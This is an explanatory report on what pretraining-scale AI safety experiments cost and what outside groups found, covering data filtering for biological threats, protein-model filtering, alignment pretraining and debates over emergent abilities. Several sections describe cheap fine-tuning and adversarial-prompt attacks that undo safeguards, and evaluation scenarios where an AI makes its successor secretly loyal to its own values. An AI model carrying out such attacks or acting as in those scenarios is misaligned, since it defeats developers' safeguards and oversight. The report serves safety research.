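# Pretraining-scale AI safety experiments: what outside researchers cannot afford, and proposals to give them access

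## What is a pretraining intervention, and what does it cost to test one?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns by predicting a corpus one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and the training software corrects the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions. AI safety researchers try to ensure that such models do not deceive their users, pursue aims that nobody gave them or help people cause serious harm. Most of this research starts from an existing model, but some safety questions concern the first stage of training, and the most direct way to answer those is to train new models and compare them.

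Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it web pages. This produces a base model, which will continue any text but does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. Midtraining is a shorter stage that keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, selected mix of data. Everything after that is post-training. It begins with fine-tuning on example answers, which teaches the model to respond as an assistant. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

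A pretraining intervention is a change to the data, objective or method of pretraining, made to alter the finished model's safety. Developers, the companies that train the largest models, have mostly relied on post-training for safety. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, collect evidence that the effect of post-training on safety often reaches only the first few tokens of a response, and that later fine-tuning on harmless material such as mathematics problems can erode it. Pretraining interventions are attempts to produce a deeper effect.

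### What researchers can change

The most obvious interventions change the training data. Filtering removes chosen material from the corpus so that the model does not learn from it. Rewriting keeps the material in an altered form. Sam and colleagues used a corpus from earlier work in which a small language model had rephrased harmful web pages, keeping the facts and adding an explanation of the danger. The most harmful pages became short dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. A third treatment inserted a warning marker at about 5% of token positions in harmful text, so that the model learned to predict the marker wherever harm was likely. When the model later answers a question, software can discard draft continuations that make the marker probable.

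The order of the training data matters too. The same team kept its data sources fixed but introduced the rewritten material after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training tokens, with ordinary safe text before that point.

A bolder option is to change the training objective. A funding request on Manifund, a website where donors back individual research projects, proposes pausing pretraining at several points to apply methods normally used in post-training. Such methods include training the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL on tasks whose results a program can check.

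Finally, researchers can control which parameters learn from which documents. They can limit the parameter updates from chosen documents to one part of the network, hoping that deleting this part after training will remove most of what the model learned from them. They have to decide on this before training begins, because knowledge in an ordinary model is spread across the whole network.

### Why one model is not enough

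Suppose a team filters biology papers out of a corpus, trains a model on the rest, and finds that the model does poorly on questions about pathogens. The filter may be the cause, or a model of that size might have done poorly anyway. To find out, the team needs a control arm, which is a second model trained identically except for the intervention. Another group's published model is a poor substitute because it will differ in its corpus, settings and post-training, and any of these could explain a difference in results.

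Even an experiment with a control can easily change two things at once. In the timing experiment, models that saw the rewritten material earlier also saw more of it, so both timing and dose varied. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that safety did not rise steadily with dose. That rules out the simplest explanation, that more rewritten text always makes a model safer, but an effect that peaks at an intermediate dose would produce the same pattern. Separating timing from dose would require more training runs that hold the amount of rewritten text constant and vary only when the model sees it.

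Chance also affects the results. Training software uses a number called the seed to generate a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its documents, so two runs with different seeds produce somewhat different models even if everything else is the same. The four arms of the timing experiment averaged between 35.6% and 37.2% on seven standard tests of ability. The paper gives error bands over five seeds, but judging by its appendices, these seem to reflect repeated sampling of answers and repeated fitting of a classifier to the models' internal activity. Each arm therefore appears to be a single pretraining run, which would make it impossible to tell how much of the spread in scores comes from timing.

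A modest experiment with two arms and three seeds per arm requires training six complete models. Each additional dose, start time or type of intervention adds three more.

### From operations to dollars

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, each of which counts as one FLOP. A standard approximation gives that total from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

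The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. The rule omits some work, chiefly the comparisons the network makes between tokens in a long passage. For models that send each token through only part of the network, the rule counts only the parameters that a token passes through.

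Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, converts operations into money with a formula that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set out:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour, and the factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

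Each model in the timing experiment had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens). An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at full speed the run would take about 1,700 GPU-hours. Sam and colleagues report using 32 H100s for six to seven days, or 4,600 to 5,400 GPU-hours, which means the chips averaged 32% to 37% of their peak speed. At $2 per GPU-hour, roughly the industry's going rate according to Epoch AI, one model costs about $10,000. The study tested the interventions with and without the warning marker. Three start times for each version, plus one model kept on safe text throughout, would make seven models, which would cost about $70,000 if the team trained each one from scratch.

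By the same arithmetic, a frontier-scale run, meaning one comparable in compute to the strongest models of its time, costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At 40% utilisation, that is about 350 million H100-hours, or $700 million. Denain and Wu allow utilisation of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, which would put the same run between $600 million and $2.8 billion. The upper end is probably too high here, because they chose the low utilisation for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI started from the hardware and estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. That is between 90 and 400 million GPU-hours, a range that includes the figure for Grok 4.

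Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, twice the estimate for Grok 4, which previously marked the upper end. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The chips were newer and faster than the H100, so the cost in H100-hours is only a rough guide to what OpenAI paid.

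| Training run | FLOP | H100-hours | One model at $2 an hour | Two arms, three seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | 5,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $700 million | $4.2 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 10²⁷ | 700 million | $1.4 billion | $8.4 billion |

These totals overstate what a pure pretraining experiment would need, because Epoch AI counts pretraining and post-training together. The split between them varies widely. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the base model, and RL has grown since then. Each RL operation also costs more, because the model spends much of RL generating its own attempts, which uses the chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation in their main text and 1% to 10% in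 their appendix. If, for illustration, RL took half of Grok 4's operations at 10% utilisation, the pretraining half would cost about $350 million and the RL half about $1.4 billion. An outside researcher who wanted only the base model would pay the smaller sum, but would still need a control.

### A moving target

Compute for training frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Better chips account for most of the difference, since a dollar buys about 49% more computing each year. But Epoch AI also found that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though the company's total spending on research computing was rising.

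That total is much larger than the bill for any named model. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, and Denain and Wu attribute 9.6% of it to the final training runs of released models. Two smaller Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and the equivalent figures are 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest went on trial runs at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. None of these numbers is exact. The OpenAI total relies on Epoch AI's reading of press reports about investor documents, which projected the last quarter of the year, and on a guess about how the company spreads its research costs over time. MiniMax's figure drops to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain. The percentages also measure spending, and because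 final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, their share of computing operations is probably higher.

An outside group would have to pay at least the price of the final run, and probably more, because it would first need to find settings that work at that size, and failed attempts cost money. Sam and colleagues avoided most of this expense by copying the architecture and settings of SmolLM2, a small model with a public recipe. The leading American developers do not publish their recipes, so a group without experience at frontier scale would need many trial runs, or a developer's help, to do its first experiment there.

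### What outsiders can spend

The Carnegie Mellon University group behind the timing experiment, which had one collaborator at a data company, was able to run 32 H100s for a week per model. The Manifund request gives an estimated cost for a more careful design. The applicants would first train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens to see which interventions look promising. They would then repeat the best ones on a 3-billion-parameter model with 500 billion tokens, carry out full post-training, and try to break the result. With two pretraining seeds, four seeds for each cheaper step and a 15% allowance for failures, the plan needs 247,500 GPU-hours on H200s, which match the H100's peak speed and have more memory. At $3 an hour that is $742,500, out of a total budget of $772,950. These figures are the applicants' request and don't indicate what donors usually grant.

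So much safety research stays in post-training because pretraining takes far more compute. In this budget, one uninterrupted pretraining run of the 3-billion-parameter model takes 10,000 GPU-hours, while post-training one finished model takes about 55. The largest item by far, at 160,000 GPU-hours, is resuming pretraining after each intervention. The applicants have already reduced this by branching each variant from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model part-way through training. The variants share the early part of a run, which roughly halves the number of tokens compared with starting each one from scratch. However, branches from one checkpoint also share any chance effects from that early training, and measuring how much these matter requires a second seed for the shared part. The request also includes a cheaper version, at about $390,000, which drops the second pretraining seed.

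At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, the whole $772,950 would buy a single run of about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, some 900 times smaller than Grok 4's, with no control arm. Free time on public supercomputers can stretch such a budget, but developers have far more computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. That many H100s provide 5,000 GPU-hours, the amount used in one arm of the Carnegie Mellon experiment, in about ten seconds. Over 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

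Outside researchers cannot close the gap by training for longer. The 32 chips that trained the 1.7-billion-parameter models would need about 1,250 years for a run the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI calculates that even a developer should not train for more than about nine months, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. A fixed budget buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year as the year before, but the computing used to train the strongest models grows fivefold. The largest run that a given grant can pay for therefore shrinks, relative to those models, by a factor of more than three each year.

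## What have outside researchers learned from the pretraining runs they could afford?

Training a 7-billion-parameter language model from scratch costs roughly $30,000 to $35,000 in computing, and several outside groups have trained sets of such models to test safety interventions. Their firmest result is that a model trained without text about a dangerous subject answers questions on it badly, and that an attacker needs more fine-tuning to supply the missing knowledge than to undo a safeguard added in post-training. It is less clear whether pretraining data can also make a model behave better, partly because models this small can do too little for researchers to observe their behavior directly.

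### Removing documents about biological threats

Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters are public, and train it further. Safeguards that developers add in post-training usually fail within a few hundred updates to those parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a safeguard would last longer if the model had never learned the dangerous material. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

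The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data that included extra scientific papers and practice questions. The models differed in how the team filtered these documents for material about biological threats.

The full filter has two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a large language model extracted from about 15,000 relevant biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the web text, stay in the corpus without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on some 198,000 labelled documents determines which of the rest to remove. Searching for terms takes very little compute and the classifier runs on only a small share of the corpus, so building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the compute of one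 training run.

On labelled test documents, the term list caught 98% of the threat-related ones, but about half of what it flagged was harmless. The team's "strong" filter removes every document the list flagged, including the harmless ones, which amounts to 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The "weak" filter does the same for the web documents but uses the classifier in midtraining, where it removes 5.0%. The filtered models trained on some documents twice so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

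To measure what the models had learned, the team used a public set of 1,273 four-option questions about topics such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. A model can beat the 25% expected from guessing without knowing the subject, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a second version, in which they hid the options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Guessing scores 25% on that version too.

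| Model | Options shown | Options hidden | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but still scored nine or ten points above chance when the options were shown, perhaps because their wording reveals some answers. The filters had little effect on general ability. The weak filter seems to have improved it, but nearly all of that gain comes from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and there is no obvious reason why removing biology papers would help with that. The gain may well be due to chance, but there appears to have been only one pretraining run per arm, which is too few to tell.

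The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens on the kind of paper the filter had removed. For comparison, they attacked models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. The filtered models resisted the attacks better in almost every test, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

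Filtering did not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was placed before each question. This matters for models that can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could find the same text without the model's help. Circuit breaking did make the models worse at using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

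The team also tried adding documents full of false biology to midtraining, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge would be to fill. The attempt failed. On most tests it did no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores.

O'Brien and colleagues list several other limits. They did not train their models to act as assistants, and they tested only multiple-choice knowledge, which is very different from helping someone carry out an attack. The models were also weak for their size. The unfiltered one scored 53% on the full question set, against 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta. Even where an attack on the models failed, a better one might succeed.

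One run took about 15,600 H100-hours, which would cost $31,000 at $2 an hour, but the computing contract for the project's pretraining came to $476,000. The team released eight base models, which branch from four runs on the web text. At $2 an hour, that training would have cost only about $140,000. The rest of the money may have gone to trial runs, discarded models or a higher hourly price.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

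A 10,000-step attack is long by the standards of this research, but cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such fine-tuning run takes about ten hours on a single H200, or $50. The standard formula for training compute gives about the same time. They also say that recovering the lost performance takes roughly 10,000 steps, a less favorable reading of the result than the original team's.

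O'Brien and colleagues largely concede that limited compute would not stop an attacker, since one who can run 100 training steps can run several thousand. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting the data. The threat-related papers and questions they used cost another team more than $200,000 to assemble, and collecting truly hazardous material would take more expertise. If they are right, filtering protects mainly against attackers who cannot obtain the removed text.

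Protein models are a good test of this because most of the relevant data is public. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden parts of amino-acid sequences, and biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them also at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. They compared models trained on unfiltered data with models trained without viral proteins, and at most sizes they also tried narrower filters.

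The filter lowered scores on viral proteins more in larger models. The team scored predictions about mutations by how well they ranked the effects measured in laboratories, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.20 without the filter but only 0.07 with it. On other proteins, both scores rose by 0.23. Below 650 million parameters, the filter made no significant difference to the viral protein score, so an experiment limited to small models would have missed the effect. At the largest size, most of the loss was on proteins from retroviruses, the viral family that the unfiltered models had learned best.

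Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the 3-billion-parameter model this took 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79. Recovery took more compute for larger models, but for the two largest sizes an attacker still needed less than half a percent of the pretraining compute. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering has to be combined with control over who can obtain the model or the data. They trained one seed per model and stopped at 150,000 steps, while the creators of this type of model had used 500,000. The effect of filtering was still growing at that point, so the study may understate how much a filter removes, though probably not how easily the knowledge comes back when the data is public.

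### Changing what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pretraining text about AI affects how a model behaves. Web text contains a great deal of fiction and commentary about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns to predict this text, and is then instructed to act as an AI assistant, might behave like the AI systems in the text. The researchers, half of them at a small Cambridge group called Geodesic Research, call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

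They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. The first trained on unfiltered text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for the third) or well (for the fourth). To save money, the team built the unfiltered model from a checkpoint that O'Brien and colleagues had published, and copied their architecture and most of their settings for the other three. Because the four models share an architecture and most settings, the unfiltered one is a much better control than most published models would be. Each full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which they price at $35,000.

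Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 test questions from texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make the successor either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, averaged over four wordings and both orders of the options.

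For each of 2,671 questions, other language models had written about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and behaves well, and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents included news articles, research papers and stories. The team generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook.

| Model | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
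|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples therefore helped far more than removing bad ones, and doing both lowered the first score only slightly more, to 4%. The filter was also crude. It flagged documents for phrases such as "machine learning", and one of the texts it removed was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on networking. Some of the filtered model's improvement could come from removing text that had little to do with AI.

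The effect of the bad examples is less clear. A model would score 50% by picking letters at random or by always picking the first option. The unfiltered model was already close to that, at 45%, and favored one position more strongly than any of the other models did. A rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model became more inclined to misbehave, or only that it lost a slight preference for the good answer. A variant trained on the bad examples in a short extra stage at the very end of base training provides better evidence, because it scored 73%, which is too high to be explained by guessing.

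The good examples also worked when they were added only in that final stage, the last 1% of base training. A model trained this way gave misaligned answers 1% of the time before post-training and 15% after it, compared with 13% after post-training for the model trained on the examples throughout. This is encouraging for outside researchers, because a stage that short doesn't require a new pretraining run.

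These scores may not predict how a model will act, for several reasons. Each question lists the good action next to the bad one, and a capable model can easily tell them apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Tice and colleagues take this as evidence that the questions are valid, but it also means that a model can score well by recognising which answer people expect of an AI. An AI agent in the middle of a long task isn't given a list of options, and has to notice for itself that one of its possible actions is wrong.

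The training documents also resembled the test questions. Stories about virtuous AI characters produced a much smaller improvement, and the team acknowledges that the similarity between documents and questions may be the main reason for the difference. The textbook questions partly address this worry because no training documents matched them, but the same model wrote these questions and they cover similar risks.

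In one experiment, the team did look at open-ended answers. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad advice, such as dangerous medical tips, can make it behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four of their models this way, and all four then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. No pretraining condition did consistently better than the others. The good examples had changed how the model answered by default, but did not protect it from this kind of training.

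After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered model. OLMo 2 7B, an openly developed model of about the same size, scored 8% without any such intervention. It differs in too many ways to serve as a control, but the comparison suggests that ordinary training, done well, can reach the same score. The intervention was also followed by lower scores on seven tests of ability, where average performance fell by two to four points. The model that read good examples throughout dropped from 85% to 74% on easy science questions. The team had only one seed per model, so it could not tell how much of these drops was due to chance.

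### When to introduce safety data

Sam and colleagues also compared early and late intervention, introducing safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or not at all. The best start time depended on how the researchers got answers from the model.

Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the model's ten most likely choices. With this method, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the least likely to continue a harmful text, and the model trained only on safe text was the most likely. The search that uses the warning markers to discard risky drafts, here the worse five of every ten, worked best with the model that started at 0%. Both patterns largely held after the models had learned to follow instructions. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, 20% was the best start for ordinary sampling and 0% was still the best for the search.

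The results differed again under deliberate attack. The team used a program to find strings of text that make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to it. Models that used the marker search resisted these attacks much better if they had started at 20% or 60%, while under ordinary sampling the start time made no noticeable difference. So even for a given sampling method, these results don't identify a single best start time.

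Sam and colleagues suggest that early markers help because the model has longer to associate them with harmful text. There is some evidence for this, since a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless text most cleanly in the internal activity of the model that had seen markers from the start. They suggest that a later start has its own advantage because the model learns general language and facts first, but they did not test this. The models that started later also saw less of the safety data, and each start time probably had only one run, so the exact percentages are not much of a guide for anyone else's training.

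The poor performance of the model trained only on safe text is more informative, because it seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues had noticed a similar conflict with earlier work. They suggest that filtering can remove precise facts that appear in few documents, but not tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. They checked this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better, and examples of bad answers in the prompt corrupted it much more easily.

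A model may also infer what a filter has removed. To test this, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, trained small models on an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. The training data included statements that a drug causes heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects, but the researchers removed every statement that offered a drug as a way to cause heart failure. They then trained the models to refuse requests for ways to harm people, but the models still gave harmful answers 31% of the time when the researchers wrote the first words of the answer for them. After some harmless fine-tuning, the figure was 43%. Removing the side effects as well brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

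Li and colleagues did better by inserting a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after about every hundred words of the training text. This cut the two rates to 8% and 2% with no loss of accuracy. The method also reduced the success of attacks on 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of real web text, which took about a sixth of the compute of one arm in the timing experiment. The artificial world requires only one easy inference, from "this drug causes that harm" to its reverse, so it cannot show how often real text allows such inferences. In *Deep Ignorance*, the general biology left in the corpus was evidently not enough for a 6.9-billion-parameter model to work out the answers, though a more capable model might manage it.

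### Small models and indirect measures

By the standard formula, each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, and Grok 4 took about 22,000 times as much. With limited compute, Tice and colleagues chose to train several weak models rather than fewer strong ones, so that they could compare more kinds of data. They accepted that none of the models could use tools, carry out a long task or pretend to be aligned during training, which meant the researchers could not use them to study those behaviours.

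The measures are indirect for the same reason. The biology questions test whether a model can recall facts, and the two-option scenarios test which answer it chooses. Sam and colleagues used another AI model to judge whether short responses were harmful. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody has yet worked out how a change in a protein model's test scores translates into a change in biological risk. These are all reasonable ways to test whether an intervention has any effect, but they are much less useful for estimating how much safer it would make a model that people actually use.

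None of these language-model experiments included large-scale RL, which now makes up a substantial part of frontier model training. O'Brien and colleagues tested base models, and the other teams went no further than fine-tuning on example answers or training on pairs of better and worse answers. Even that modest amount of post-training could reverse a result. Before post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining gave misaligned answers 51% of the time, against 45% for the unfiltered model. After identical post-training, the rates were 27% and 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target, but a model trained on the same kind of documents only near the end of base training still gave more misaligned answers than the unfiltered model after post-training.

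## Which safety questions change with the size of the pretraining run?

The compute gap between the models outside researchers have trained and frontier models matters only for questions whose answers change within that range. Size can affect an answer in three ways. A small model may lack the ability or behaviour being studied; for example, it cannot sabotage a long task if it cannot carry one out. An intervention may also have a stronger or weaker effect on a larger model. Maiwald and colleagues, for example, found that removing viral proteins made a significant difference only in models with at least 650 million parameters. Or the effect may exist at every size, but the test fails to detect it in small models because they score no better than guessing with or without the intervention.

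Researchers need to know which of these applies because the remedies differ so much in price. If the behaviour is absent, they need a more capable model to study it, though they may not have to pretrain it themselves. If the effect changes with size, they need runs at several sizes. If the test is faulty, they may need only a better scoring rule, which costs almost nothing. But chance-level scores from small models look the same in every case, and researchers have argued since 2022 about how to interpret them.

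### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could barely add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. DeepMind's Gopher did better than guessing on a test of truthfulness only at 280 billion parameters. Better data and longer training have since lowered many of these thresholds.

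Researchers can easily mistake a limit of scale for a flaw in a model's design, as one of these cases shows. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later succeeded at the task without those changes, using 540 billion parameters and about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

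Training methods can have thresholds too. In experiments that Wei and colleagues describe, fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models of up to 8 billion parameters worse at new tasks but made a 68-billion-parameter model better. Such fine-tuning is now a standard part of post-training, but a team that could afford only the smaller models would have had good reason to abandon it. Other researchers soon made the method work in smaller models of a different design, so its success depended on the model's design as well as its size.

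If dangerous abilities can appear like this, experiments on small models may give no warning of them. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a less alarming explanation, that the sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. They found that over 92% of the abilities earlier annotators had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first, so neither rewards a model for getting closer to the right answer.

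Consider a task with ten steps, all of which must be right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors on different steps are independent, then

probability of completing the task = *p*¹⁰

Suppose that a series of increasingly large models improves steadily, by about ten percentage points per step each time:

| Model | Accuracy per step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|---|
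| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 34.9% |
| F | 99% | 90.4% |

The middle column rises in a nearly straight line, while the last column stays close to zero for three models and then increases sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 such tasks, model A has a 91% chance of solving none and model B has a 55% chance, so a researcher could easily conclude that both lack the ability.

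Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. When they still counted wrong answers but added many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

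Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, as they acknowledge, because a model that misunderstands the task may get every step wrong, and one that checks its work may recover from a mistake. The jump also matters even if the scoring explains it, since someone who needs all ten steps gets almost nothing from model B and a great deal from model F. But a researcher who measures the individual steps may be able to predict the change.

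Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They warned that scoring by exact match can hide gradual progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that small models assigned more probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed near chance. They also pointed out that many jumps occurred on tasks where the model only chooses a category, so errors could not accumulate over a long answer.

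### What later work concluded

Choosing a better scoring rule solved only part of the problem. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines multiple-choice tests, which most of the safety experiments described earlier rely on. A model's choice depends on the probability it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4% but raises that of a wrong answer from 1% to 5%, it will now choose the wrong answer even though it has become better at predicting the right one.

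On a science exam, the probability models gave to the right answer rose reliably with compute for about 90% of the questions. Measured relative to the probabilities of the other options, it rose reliably for only about 40%. A smoother score based on the same comparison did not restore the trend. So a small model's multiple-choice results can be a poor guide to a larger model's, even without a sudden change between the two sizes.

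Other evidence points to real thresholds. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared the test scores of more than 30 models, all trained on the same data, with their pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which used exam questions and school mathematics problems, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all scored no better than chance until the loss dropped to about 2.2. The threshold remained when the team scored the exams by the probability the models assigned to the right answer.

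Size mattered here only because it lowers the loss, and training a small model for longer does that too. But the team also trained 28 smaller models for shorter periods, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and none clearly beat chance on those four tests. The largest of these runs used about as much compute as one arm of the bigger outside safety experiments. The loss figure of 2.2 applies only to this team's corpus and tokenizer, so other researchers cannot use it to check their own models.

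*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also rejects the idea that the jumps vanish when the scoring method changes, and lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among the exceptions. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give a more useful account in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small networks to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A typical chart with one model per size would also show a jump.

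The team could not train hundreds of large language models, so they approximated this with Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. They replaced the last layer with random values, using 80 different seeds, and continued training on news text mixed with exam questions. With 10% exam questions, the half-billion-parameter models split into a group that never learned the answer format and a group that scored at or above chance. The split was still visible under a continuous score. All 80 of the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored at or above chance. In the addition experiments, the smallest size at which any seed succeeded was well below the size at which most did.

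Fully pretrained models behave in much the same way. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether EleutherAI's Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence, using five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds for each. Every model with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds. Each model that learned the task did so abruptly, at the same time as a change in its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Copying the new patterns into a checkpoint from just before the jump recovered most of the improvement.

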